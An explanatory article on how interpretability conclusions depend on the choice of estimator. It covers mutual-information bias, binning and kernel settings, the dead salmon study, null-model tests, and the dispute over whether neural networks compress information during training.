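# Interpretability findings that turned out to depend on the estimator

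## What an estimator is, and how a finding can depend on it

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network holds at each stage of its computation, in what form, and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. Researchers cannot observe these things directly, so they record numbers from inside the network, apply a statistical procedure to them and draw a conclusion from the result. In several well-documented cases, the conclusion weakened or no longer held when other researchers measured the same thing another way.

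A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to improve the network's answers on a set of examples. Training doesn't label the activations, so researchers have to use measurements to work out what they mean.

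### Estimand and estimator

The estimand is the quantity a claim is about. The estimator is the whole procedure that turns finite data into a value for that quantity, including every setting the researcher chose.

Suppose someone wants to know the average height of the thousand pupils at a school. That average is the estimand. The person stops thirty pupils at the gate, measures them in their shoes, rounds to the nearest centimetre and takes the mean. This whole procedure, including the shoes and the rounding, is the estimator. Another thirty pupils would give a slightly different mean, and the spread of these means over repeated samples is the estimator's variance. The shoes consistently add two or three centimetres. This error is bias, and measuring all thousand pupils would not remove it. If last year's survey measured pupils in their socks, they would appear to have grown since then.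 That apparent growth is an artifact, meaning a result that comes from the estimator and not from the property it is supposed to measure.

The usual measure of an estimator's combined error is its mean squared error, which equals its bias squared plus its variance (Effenberger, 2013, *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience*). Repeating the same measurement reveals only the variance, so a biased estimator can give very repeatable results that are wrong.

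### Entropy and mutual information

Some of the best-known disputes concern the amount of information that a layer carries about its input. Information theory measures this in bits, starting from entropy, the average uncertainty about the value of a variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die about 2.58 bits, and a coin that always lands heads 0 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

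I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If two fair coins land independently, the pair has four equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the coins always match, the pair has only two outcomes and an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If they match nine times out of ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

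These sums need the true probabilities, which a researcher with real data does not have. The simplest workaround is the plug-in estimator, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose four tosses of the two independent coins give heads–heads, heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–tails. The observed frequencies give entropies of 0.81 and 1 bit for the single coins and 1.5 bits for the pair. The plug-in estimate of the shared information is therefore 0.31 bits, although the true value is zero.

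More tosses would shrink the error, but it does not average out over repetitions, because the plug-in estimate can never fall below zero and almost always lands above it. The cause lies in the entropies. As *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves, the plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low on average: the function −p log p curves downwards, so random scatter in the observed frequencies lowers its mean. With K possible outcomes and N samples the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats, where a nat is a unit of about 1.44 bits. The pair (X,Y) has more possible outcomes than X or Y alone and so the largest shortfall, and the formula for mutual information subtracts the entropy of the pair. The result comes out too high. For variables with r and s possible values and n samples, Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual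 Information*, derives a bias of approximately

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n) nats.

Bâ illustrates the bias with a made-up insurance portfolio that has three age classes of driver and four classes of claim. The true mutual information between age and claim is 0.0097 nats. With 100 policyholders, the expected bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value.

### Settings that change the answer

Activations are continuous, so a researcher has to sort them into bins before counting frequencies. The researcher can freely choose the number of bins, as Effenberger notes, and the choice strongly affects the estimate. With a single bin, the estimated information is zero whatever the network does. With 1,000 samples, going from four bins per variable to ten raises the expected bias in Bâ's formula ninefold, from 0.0045 to 0.0405 nats.

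At the extreme, nearly every sample has its own bin, so the bin identifies the sample and the plug-in estimate approaches its maximum. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the standard bias correction averaged 0.11 bits where the bins were crowded, less than the variation between random seeds. Where most samples had few or no neighbours in their bins, the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.025 bits across five seeds, but the correction had grown to 3.7 bits. Subtracting it left a negative average, which is impossible for mutual information. The correction assumes many samples per bin, so it had failed too, and the low variation between seeds revealed neither problem.

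Other estimators have settings that work in much the same way. A kernel estimator replaces each data point with a smooth bump and adds the bumps up. Bumps that are too wide blur real structure, and bumps that are too narrow reproduce random quirks of the sample. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe that is too simple misses information in the activations, while one that is too flexible can learn the task itself and score well using little information from the network. Settings also affect the search for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that carry out a behaviour. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied one toolkit to one model and one task under different settings. Of the settings that gave an answer, 48% pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones.

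### The dead salmon and four kinds of failure

Brain imaging researchers faced a similar problem earlier. Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009) that they had put a dead salmon into a brain scanner, shown it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, separately for each voxel, a small block of the image. At a threshold of p < 0.001, they found an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

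A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 of them will pass a threshold of one in a thousand by chance. When the team applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even after they relaxed the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25. Such corrections were well known and came with all the major software packages, but about a quarter of the comparable studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used them.

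*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, is named after this fish. It reports a similar result in a language model with random weights, whose activations still correlated "significantly" with the sentiment of film reviews. More usefully, it distinguishes four failures that people tend to group together as fragility.

Estimation error includes variation from finite data, random seeds and settings, as well as errors from failing to correct for multiple comparisons, as in the dead salmon fMRI study. For example, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found that small changes in the input data or settings produced very different circuits for the same behaviour.

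Misspecification means that even the best explanation the estimator allows fits the data badly, as when a researcher fits a straight line to activations that lie on a circle.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons* constructs a tiny network with two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so switching off one node alone leaves the output correct. One researcher can therefore report A as the circuit and another B, both with perfect scores. Preferring the smaller circuit does not help because the two are the same size. More data of the same sort cannot distinguish the two explanations, but forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 can. The output then becomes 1, which an explanation containing only B cannot predict.

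The last failure occurs when researchers claim something different from what they measured. For instance, they may find that a probe can read a concept out of the activations and conclude that the network computes that concept.

*The Dead Salmons* argues that non-identifiability is the most fundamental of the four and causes most of the trouble. But non-identifiability is not needed to explain every case. A biased estimator with an unlucky bin width can produce a false finding even when the estimand has one clear value.

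### Null models and the Monte Carlo p-value

One defence is to run the same analysis on a null model, a system in which the claimed structure cannot exist. This might be the same network with random weights, which tests whether training produced the structure. Another option is the same data with shuffled labels, which tests whether the procedure would find a pattern even when the labels are arbitrary.

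The test goes as follows. The researcher computes a score on the real network, such as a probe's accuracy, then builds B null models and repeats the entire procedure on each of them. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models (B = 20), the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which occurs when every null score is below the observed score. If one null score equals or exceeds the observed score, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result no longer passes the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 null models, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099.

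The added ones follow from the logic of the test. If the real network is not special, its score is one more draw from the same pool, and each of the 21 possible ranks is equally likely, so its chance of coming first is 1/21, not zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated what happens when the ones are left out. With twenty null draws, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm 9.5% of the time. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them had any effect, and no later correction for multiple tests could remove them.

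Beating a null model rules out the emptiest explanations and leaves many others standing. In experiments on features that a model had learned from language-model activations, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that rejected all 16 null features, yet when the researchers removed the features that had passed, only 45% of those they could evaluate had the specific effect on the network's predictions that their labels implied. (For matched control features the figure was 0.5%, so the test was far from worthless.)

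### A second estimator

The question to ask about each disputed finding is whether it still holds when a second, differently built estimator is applied to the same network. This check complements a null model, which keeps the estimator and changes the network.

Agreement between two estimators is stronger evidence when they are built differently. Two histograms with similar bin widths have similar biases and will tend to agree for that reason, just as two height surveys that measure people in shoes would agree on heights that are too large. A nearest-neighbour method works from distances between data points and needs no bins, so it makes different errors.

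Disagreement between two estimators is harder to interpret, because the second may be the worse one. Both may also be accurate but measure different estimands that share a name, in which case the dispute is about what the original claim meant. Testing both on a system with a known answer, such as the two independent coins, can show which one detects information that isn't there, though an estimator that works on two coins may still fail on a layer with thousands of activations.

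## The claim that networks first fit and then compress, and how binning shaped it

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that a network's layers first gain information about the labels and then, for most of training, lose information about their inputs. They suggested that this loss helps networks generalise to inputs that were not in the training data. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, an update of a 2018 conference paper), reran the original code and found that the loss depended on the type of unit in the network and on how the researcher binned the activations.

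### The information bottleneck

Tishby and two colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a definition of a good summary. Suppose X is an input, Y is its label and T is a summary computed from X alone. In an image of a handwritten 7, the slant of the stroke and the thickness of the pen take up many bits but hardly help anyone to tell which digit it is. A good summary keeps the information that X carries about Y and drops as much of the rest as possible. The method therefore looks for the T that minimises

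I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The number β sets how many extra bits about the input are worth keeping to gain one extra bit about the label. Because the summary T is computed from the input X alone, it cannot carry more information about the label than about the input, so an empty summary is best when β is 1 or less. Larger values of β give summaries that keep more information about both the input and the label. The best summaries for all values of β form a curve showing the most information about the label that a summary can carry for a given amount of information about the input.

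In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed treating each layer of a network as a summary of this kind and plotting it as a point in the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. A layer receives its input only through the layer before it, so neither quantity can increase from one layer to the next (the data processing inequality). Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible re-encoding of the activations, which should let researchers compare networks with quite different weights on the same axes. Both properties hold for the true mutual information, but binned estimates can violate them.

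### The experiment and the claims

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task small enough to enumerate. Each input is 12 binary digits representing points on a sphere, so there are 4096 possible patterns, all equally likely. The label is binary and does not change when the sphere rotates. Grouping patterns that are rotations of each other gives 64 groups, and a pattern's group carries all the information the pattern has about the label. A layer could therefore keep all the label information, about 0.99 bits, while keeping at most 6 of the input's 12 bits.

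Their network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each hidden unit added up its weighted inputs and applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's activation fell into for all 4096 input patterns. In the ten-unit layer, each pattern becomes a list of ten bin numbers, and patterns with the same list are treated as indistinguishable. Since the input fully determines the list, the estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the lists. The count covers every possible input, so the plug-in estimator's small-sample bias does not arise, and the problem with the estimate comes from the binning.

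Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights. For the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, the estimate of I(X;T), the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations, fell. All 50 networks followed similar paths, so the estimate had low variance, but it could still have been biased.

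Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby took these curves to show that deep networks have a compression phase. They attributed it to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which computes each weight change from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, the average change was much larger than the variation between batches. Later the variation dominated, and the weights moved almost at random while the error stayed low. They argued that this random movement spreads the weights as widely as a low error allows, which also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's activations are known. I(X;T) equals H(X) − H(X|T), and H(X) is constant, so the information about the input must fall.

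They also claimed, more tentatively, that compression helps networks to generalise, but their own results complicated this. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers lost information about the label during the compression phase. They attributed the overfitting in that case mainly to compression.

The argument about random movement also implied that if many unrelated sets of weights perform about equally well, interpreting a single neuron is practically meaningless.

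### Why the true information stays put

The networks in this dispute are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose a single unit has a continuous activation h, computed from a continuous input X. Knowing X fixes h to every decimal place. Sorting h into bins gives a finite amount of information, but halving the width of the bins adds about one bit, and a researcher can go on halving them forever. The true mutual information is therefore infinite. In terms of entropies,

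I(h;X) = H(h) − H(h|X),

where the continuous entropy of a quantity that is known exactly, H(h|X), is minus infinity. This was no secret: as Saxe and colleagues point out, Tishby and Zaslavsky had noted it in 2015.

The mutual information between the input and a layer is finite if the inputs come from a fixed set, but then it is usually constant. If N equally likely inputs all produce different activations, the layer carries log₂ N bits about the input, or 12 bits for 4096 patterns. A tanh layer with random weights will almost certainly give every pattern its own activations, even if some differ only in a distant decimal place. A network can lose information if it uses the more common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Any two inputs that make all of a layer's sums negative produce identical activations. So in exact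 arithmetic, ReLU networks can lose information more readily than tanh networks, which is the reverse of what the binned estimates would show.

Computers also round numbers, but a standard 32-bit number can take roughly four billion values, compared with 30 bins in the original experiment. When Saxe and colleagues used the machine's full precision as their bins, the estimate for most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. It fell only in the smallest layers near the output, toward the end of training, when some tanh activations were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer stored them as the same number.

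A coarse binned estimate of the information a layer carries about its input can change even when the information does not. Suppose 512 inputs produce activations in four tight clusters of 128 points each. For this same layer, the estimate is 0 bits if one bin covers everything, 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, and log₂ 512 = 9 bits if every point has its own bin. If the bin width is fixed and at first separates all the points, the estimate drops from 9 bits towards 2 as training pulls each cluster together, although no two points have merged. The drop reflects a real increase in clustering, but clustering is a different estimand from information about the input.

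### One unit and thirty bins

Saxe and colleagues reduced the problem to one input and one hidden unit. The input x follows a standard normal distribution, the unit computes h = tanh(wx), and 30 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1. The estimated information is the entropy of the binned value of h. The probability of each bin can be computed exactly from the normal distribution, so there is no sampling error.

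With w = 0.1, about 99% of the activations fall into the eight middle bins, and the estimate is 2.64 bits. With w = 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the estimate rises to 4.88 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91. With w = 100, nearly every input drives the unit to one end of its range, so the two outermost bins hold 98.7% of the activations and the estimate drops to 1.15 bits. No information is lost in any of the three cases, because applying the inverse of tanh to h and dividing by w recovers x exactly.

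A ReLU unit with bins of the same width, 1/15, behaves differently:

| Weight w | tanh unit, bits | ReLU unit, bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 6.8 |

Half of the inputs to the ReLU unit are negative, so their activations always land in the bin that contains zero. The other half spread over more and more bins as the weight w grows, because the activation has no upper bound. At large weights, each doubling of w adds about half a bit to the estimate. Neither this rise nor the fall in the tanh unit is caused by learning.

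Weights tend to grow during training. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a tanh network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function of its input. To learn a harder task, the network must increase its weights until some units reach the curved part of tanh. Increasing the weight of a single tanh unit produces the reported rise and fall, even if the unit learns nothing.

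### What happened in full networks

Saxe and colleagues ran the original code and reproduced the original result, in which the tanh network compressed. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and divided the range up to the largest activation over all of training into 100 equal bins. With these changes, the information about the input rose steadily in every ReLU layer.

They tried two other estimators. For P inputs with activation vectors hᵢ, a kernel estimator with Gaussian bumps of variance σ² gives an upper bound on the information of

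−(1/P) Σᵢ log [(1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)].

The bound equals log P if all the points lie much further apart than σ, and zero if they all coincide. The group also estimated each layer's entropy with a nearest-neighbour method. On the original task, both methods showed compression in tanh networks and none in ReLU networks, though the kernel estimator showed less of it than binning had. The kernel estimator gave the same contrast in a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, but this test took so much computation that it was limited to a single training run. Softsign, which resembles tanh but levels off more gently, compressed modestly, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, did not compress.

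This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because all three estimators, though built differently, set a fixed scale for what counts as a difference between activations. The kernel estimator assumed noise with a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32, in a unit whose whole range is 2. The nearest-neighbour entropy differs from the information by a constant only if one assumes noise of the same size everywhere. Saxe and colleagues stress that a better estimate of the same quantity would not have helped, because the network itself contains neither bins nor noise.

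They then spaced the bins evenly over each unit's input, before tanh is applied, rather than over its output. This packs the bins tightly near output values of −1 and 1. Under this binning, the same tanh network, trained in the same way, no longer showed compression in most of its layers. Some later layers also appeared to carry more information than earlier ones, which the data processing inequality forbids. The estimates can violate the inequality because the analyst bins each layer separately, so the noise that binning adds to one layer does not pass on to the next.

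Linear networks, whose units apply no nonlinear function, allowed a test without estimation error. Saxe and colleagues trained a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. Because every quantity was Gaussian, they could calculate the information exactly once they had assumed noise of variance 1 on the hidden layer, and they found that it did not fall. This rules out some other routes to compression in that setting, such as units becoming highly correlated. However, all the inputs had the same variance, whereas in real data the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant, a possibility the group did not investigate.

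The proposed cause of compression, randomness in the training updates, held up less well than the compression phase itself. In full-batch gradient descent, each update uses the whole training set, so the updates contain no randomness. Tanh networks trained this way compressed about as much as those trained on random batches. ReLU and linear networks also went from large to small average updates, relative to the updates' variation, without compressing. Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument, because high entropy in the weights gives no general reason to expect a high H(X|T). The entropy of the weights describes how much they would vary between training runs, while H(X|T) describes the uncertainty about the input in one trained network.

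They found networks that compressed and networks that did not, and each group included some that generalised well and some that generalised badly. Some tanh networks compressed and generalised well, while others, trained on 30% of the data, continued to compress as they overfitted. One linear network generalised well and another overfitted badly, and neither compressed. These examples show that measured compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation, although the two could still be correlated across many networks.

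One intuition behind the theory did hold up, which is that a network has to ignore inputs that are pure noise if it is to generalise well. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The layer's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, as the theory would suggest. But it fell while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards, and the total information about the input did not fall.

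### The original authors' reply

The argument began before the critique was published. During the conference's public review in 2017, the original authors posted a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, they accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that showed both fitting and compression. Saxe and colleagues responded with the kernel and nearest-neighbour results, in which their own ReLU networks still did not compress. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that ReLU networks never compress, but not to restore the claim that deep networks generally do.

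In the abstract of his March 2018 talk, *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, Tishby still attributed the networks' optimal trade-off to the proposed cause, the noise in their gradients.

A revised version of the 2017 paper, which Shwartz-Ziv included in his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), gives a fuller reply. His best objection is that Saxe and colleagues binned ReLU activations over one range for all layers and epochs, set by the largest activation that ever occurred. If that activation is 50 and there are 100 bins, each bin is 0.5 wide. When a layer's activations are all below 0.5 early in training, they fall into a single bin and the layer appears to carry no information. As its activations grow, the estimate has to rise. Shwartz-Ziv makes the same complaint about the fixed noise in the kernel estimator, and argues that for ReLU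 units the noise level should adapt to each layer at each stage of training. He also cites several later studies that found compression in ReLU networks with other estimators.

The objection is sound, so the rising ReLU curves are poor evidence about what the networks retain. But it also applies to the original result. Shwartz-Ziv defends fixed bins for tanh on the grounds that its range is known in advance. The range determines where the bins should end but not how to space them, and spacing them differently removed most of the compression.

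He responds to the problem of infinite information by saying that researchers can add noise solely for the measurement, and he cites work in which a network with noise performed much like the original and learned similar representations. The noise makes the information finite, but researchers still have to choose how much to add, and that choice undermines comparisons between networks. For example, a linear network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, both equal to 1. With a standard normal input and noise of variance 1 assumed on the hidden unit, the information is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Multiplying the first weight by ten and dividing the second by ten leaves the output the same for every input but raises the measured information to ½ log₂ 101, or 3.33 bits.

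Shwartz-Ziv cites a generalisation bound from his later work with Tishby and a colleague, in which each bit of compression has the same effect as doubling the number of training examples. The two networks in this example differ by 2.83 bits, which would correspond to a sevenfold difference in training data, yet they make exactly the same errors. The bound could still hold for both networks, since an upper bound may be loose, but the measured compression cannot explain their performance.

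He added one new experiment on the role of randomness. Across batch sizes, the point at which compression began moved roughly in line with the point at which variation between batches took over. The theory predicts this, but we would also expect it if both points depended on how quickly the network reduced its error. The experiment does not explain why networks trained without random batches compressed just as well.

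The choice of bins is arbitrary unless the network itself computes with rounded activations. Lorenzen and colleagues later trained such networks, which let them calculate the information exactly. On the original task, they found that only the last of the hidden layers showed compression, and only with tanh.

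## What other estimators found about compression during training

Binning is one of several ways to estimate how much information a layer carries about its input. After the dispute over the 2017 experiment, other researchers repeated it with estimators based on kernels, adaptive bins, added noise, similarity matrices, neural networks and compressed data. Each has a setting comparable to bin width, and the value chosen for it often determined whether a network appeared to compress.

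### Kernels of fixed width

Kernel width plays the same role in a kernel estimator as bin width does in a binning estimator. Saxe and colleagues fixed the kernel's variance at 0.1 and found compression in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed this result alongside 19 other sets of experiments. He noticed that the kernel method's upper bound on a layer's information was often lower than the binned estimate. Binning can only discard information, so an upper bound for the layer itself could not be lower. The kernel method's bound applies to the layer after the analyst has added noise, which is a different quantity.

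Other groups using fixed kernels got different results. According to Geiger, Abrol and Tanner found no compression in a 200-layer network with either tanh or ReLU. Fang and colleagues reported a digit classifier with 96.93% accuracy and used a kernel to estimate that its last layer carried about 1 bit of information about the label. Fano's inequality implies that the last layer of a classifier this accurate on ten equally common digits must carry at least 3.0 bits. The estimate was about two bits too low, probably because the kernel was too wide, even though information about the label is finite and well defined.

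### Bins and kernels that adapt to each layer

Fixed-width bins work poorly for ReLU networks, because the largest activation can differ by a factor of a hundred between layers and epochs. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) therefore redrew the bins for every layer at every epoch so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. They also built an adaptive kernel estimator, which scales its noise to the layer's largest activation at that epoch.

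Equal-count bins remove the artifact that a single growing weight produces in a tanh unit. In exact arithmetic, thirty such bins give log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits at every value of the weight, because the bin edges move with the activations.

Chelombiev and colleagues trained networks on the original 12-digit task. In one ReLU network, the fixed kernel showed no compression in any hidden layer, while the adaptive kernel showed it in two, and the adaptive bins gave similar results. The pattern varied with the starting weights. In some ReLU networks the information fell and then rose, in some it only rose, and in some it hardly changed. These changes mostly cancelled out when averaged over 50 random starts. The results from the adaptive estimators therefore refute the claim that ReLU networks never compress, but they don't show that such networks generally do.

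Tanh networks still compressed the most. The new bins cancel the effect of growing weights in a single unit, so this compression must come from either real clustering across units or activations that the computer had rounded to exactly −1 or 1. Several smooth variants of ReLU that do not level off at large values also compressed on average. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, produced strong compression in ReLU networks late in training.

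Accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers. Geiger finds the output result plausible, because a network that grows more confident produces fewer distinct output patterns. He considers the adaptive bins hard to interpret because they are narrowest where activations accumulate.

### Noise inside the network

To measure information in a deterministic network, the analyst has to choose a scale, such as a bin width, that the network does not use. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit during both training and measurement. Later layers receive the noisy values, so the information is finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality. The standard deviation of the noise, β, replaces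 the bin width.

Small amounts of noise barely changed the networks. On 10,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network averaged 50 errors without noise, 51 with β = 0.1 and 2,200 with β = 0.5. At low noise, the activations also stayed close to those of the noiseless network.

To estimate a layer's information, the group ran the inputs through the network, placed a Gaussian bump on each activation and calculated the entropy of the mixture. They then subtracted the average entropy that remained when they fed in the same input repeatedly. The estimator's error has a proved upper limit, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units. For one plot, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would have taken four billion samples. The group used four million, after checking that more samples did not change the curves.

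They explained compression with a single tanh unit and four equally likely inputs, where −3, −1 and 1 share one label and 3 has the other. The unit's weight starts at zero, so all four activations coincide and carry no information. As the weight grows, the activations spread apart, and four fully separate activations would carry 2 bits. Then the activations for −3 and −1 merge at the flat end of tanh, which would leave 1.5 bits. The activation for 1 then joins them, which would leave 0.81 bits. The information falls because inputs with the same label become indistinguishable under the noise.

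The result depends on β even here. With more noise, the three activations on the same side are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the two classes separate. Similarly, in a full network with large noise, the units saturated and the activations clustered, but the information hardly fell.

With β = 0.005, the original tanh network compressed, and information rose when the activations spread out and fell when they clustered. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty that kept the units' weight vectors close to unit length and at right angles to one another. Most units no longer saturated, the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. In the network that compressed, the test loss began to rise at around epoch 3,200 while two layers were still compressing. A linear network also compressed, so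 saturation is not the only cause of clustering. ReLU networks showed almost no compression because some activations gathered at zero while others spread out without limit.

In noisy networks, the compression is a real loss of information because the noise is part of the computation. Lorenzen and colleagues object that these networks differ qualitatively from the deterministic ones people use. For deterministic networks, Goldfeld and colleagues claim only that the entropy of the binned activations varies with clustering, and that the earlier studies were therefore measuring clustering.

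Binning can miss clustering too. In the noiseless MNIST network, even two bins per unit gave nearly all 10,000 images their own patterns in every layer, so the estimate stayed near its maximum of 9.21 nats. Yet images of the same digit moved closer together in the later layers, and binned entropy fell for most individual units in the third layer.

### Similarity matrices

Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, avoided estimating probabilities altogether. For a batch of N inputs, they calculated the similarity of every pair of activation vectors,

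Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / σ²),

and divided the resulting matrix by N. Its eigenvalues λᵢ, numbers that summarise how the similarities are arranged, add up to 1 like probabilities, and the entropy is

S = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ.

This is the limiting case of a family of entropies named after Alfréd Rényi. Multiplying the matrices for the input and the layer entry by entry and rescaling the result gives a matrix whose entropy is the joint entropy. The usual formula then gives mutual information.

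The kernel width σ replaces bin width. With a batch of 100, the entropy is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits if all activations are far apart relative to σ, zero if they coincide, and log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits if they form ten tight, equal clusters. The group chose σ for each hidden layer by trying many widths and keeping the one whose similarity matrix best matched a matrix of the labels. This favours widths at which the classes look like clusters, so the method is well suited to detecting class structure but poorly suited to testing neutrally whether information has been lost.

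With this estimator, a fully connected network trained on MNIST showed a fitting phase followed by compression, whether it used tanh or ReLU. A small convolutional network changed little outside its output layer. In VGG16, a much larger image classifier, several layers compressed when the group used training images for the estimates, but only the output layer did when they used test images. Early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on held-out images stops improving, often came before compression began. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that compression may be linked to overfitting, the opposite of the role proposed for it in 2017.

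Yu and colleagues had used a related matrix method and set the kernel width by a rule of thumb. Geiger reports that they found no compression in a convolutional network, even though its sigmoid units level off at both ends, as tanh units do. The two groups trained different networks, so the kernel width may not be the only reason their results differ.

### Neural estimators and the log N ceiling

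Another approach trains a second neural network to do the estimating. MINE, the best-known example, learns a function f that gives high values to true pairs of input x and activation t and low values to shuffled pairs. For any such function,

I(X;T) ≥ E_true[f(x,t)] − ln E_shuffled[exp f(x,t)],

where E is an average over true or shuffled pairs. Training f raises the right-hand side, ideally until it reaches the mutual information. The settings now include the size of the second network, how long it trains and whether the analyst adds noise.

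*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) showed why such a bound is unreliable when the information is large. Suppose f equals F on all N true pairs in the sample and 0 on all N shuffled pairs. The estimate is then F, which can be as large as the second network allows. But a kind of shuffled pair that occurs with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of being missing from the sample. If f equals F on those unseen pairs, the true value of the second term is at least F − ln N. A bound that allows for this possibility cannot exceed F − (F − ln N) = ln N.

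They proved a similar limit for any estimator that, whatever the distribution of the data, returns a value no greater than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Given N samples (at least 50), such an estimator will return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. For 60,000 images, the limit is 27 nats, or 39 bits. The limit reaches 100 bits only at about 90 trillion samples. They also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a manageable number of samples.

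The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every distribution, so researchers can still get better estimates of large mutual information by assuming something about the data or by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose subtracting one entropy estimate from another, which has no such guarantee but outperformed existing bounds in their synthetic tests. For deterministic networks with continuous inputs, the true mutual information is infinite, so no finite lower bound can come close to it.

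Neural estimates of compression disagree widely. In Geiger's account, Elad and colleagues added noise for the measurement and saw no compression unless they penalised large weights. Jónsson and colleagues, who apparently added no noise, found compression in the deep layers of VGG16 from the first epoch but little in the early layers. Darlow and Storkey measured how well a generative model could recover images from a layer's activations and found compression at the end of training, mostly in the early layers.

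### Compressing the data before estimating

High-dimensional data often vary in only a few important ways, so Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, compressed the data before estimating information. They reduced each MNIST image to four numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a short code and rebuild them from it. For the layers, they used principal component analysis to keep the four directions in which the activations varied most. They added a little noise to the network to keep the information finite, then applied a nearest-neighbour estimator to the compressed data. This method requires choosing the number of dimensions and the amount of noise instead of a bin width.

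They tested the procedure on artificial images of rectangles and smooth blobs for which the true mutual information was known. The best version tracked the true values well, but the same kinds of estimator failed completely on the uncompressed images.

In a convolutional MNIST classifier, they found several phases of fitting and compression, but no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of phases seemed to vary between layers. The network first switched from fitting to compression when its error began to fall faster, whereas the 2017 account placed compression in a long late stage of slow improvement.

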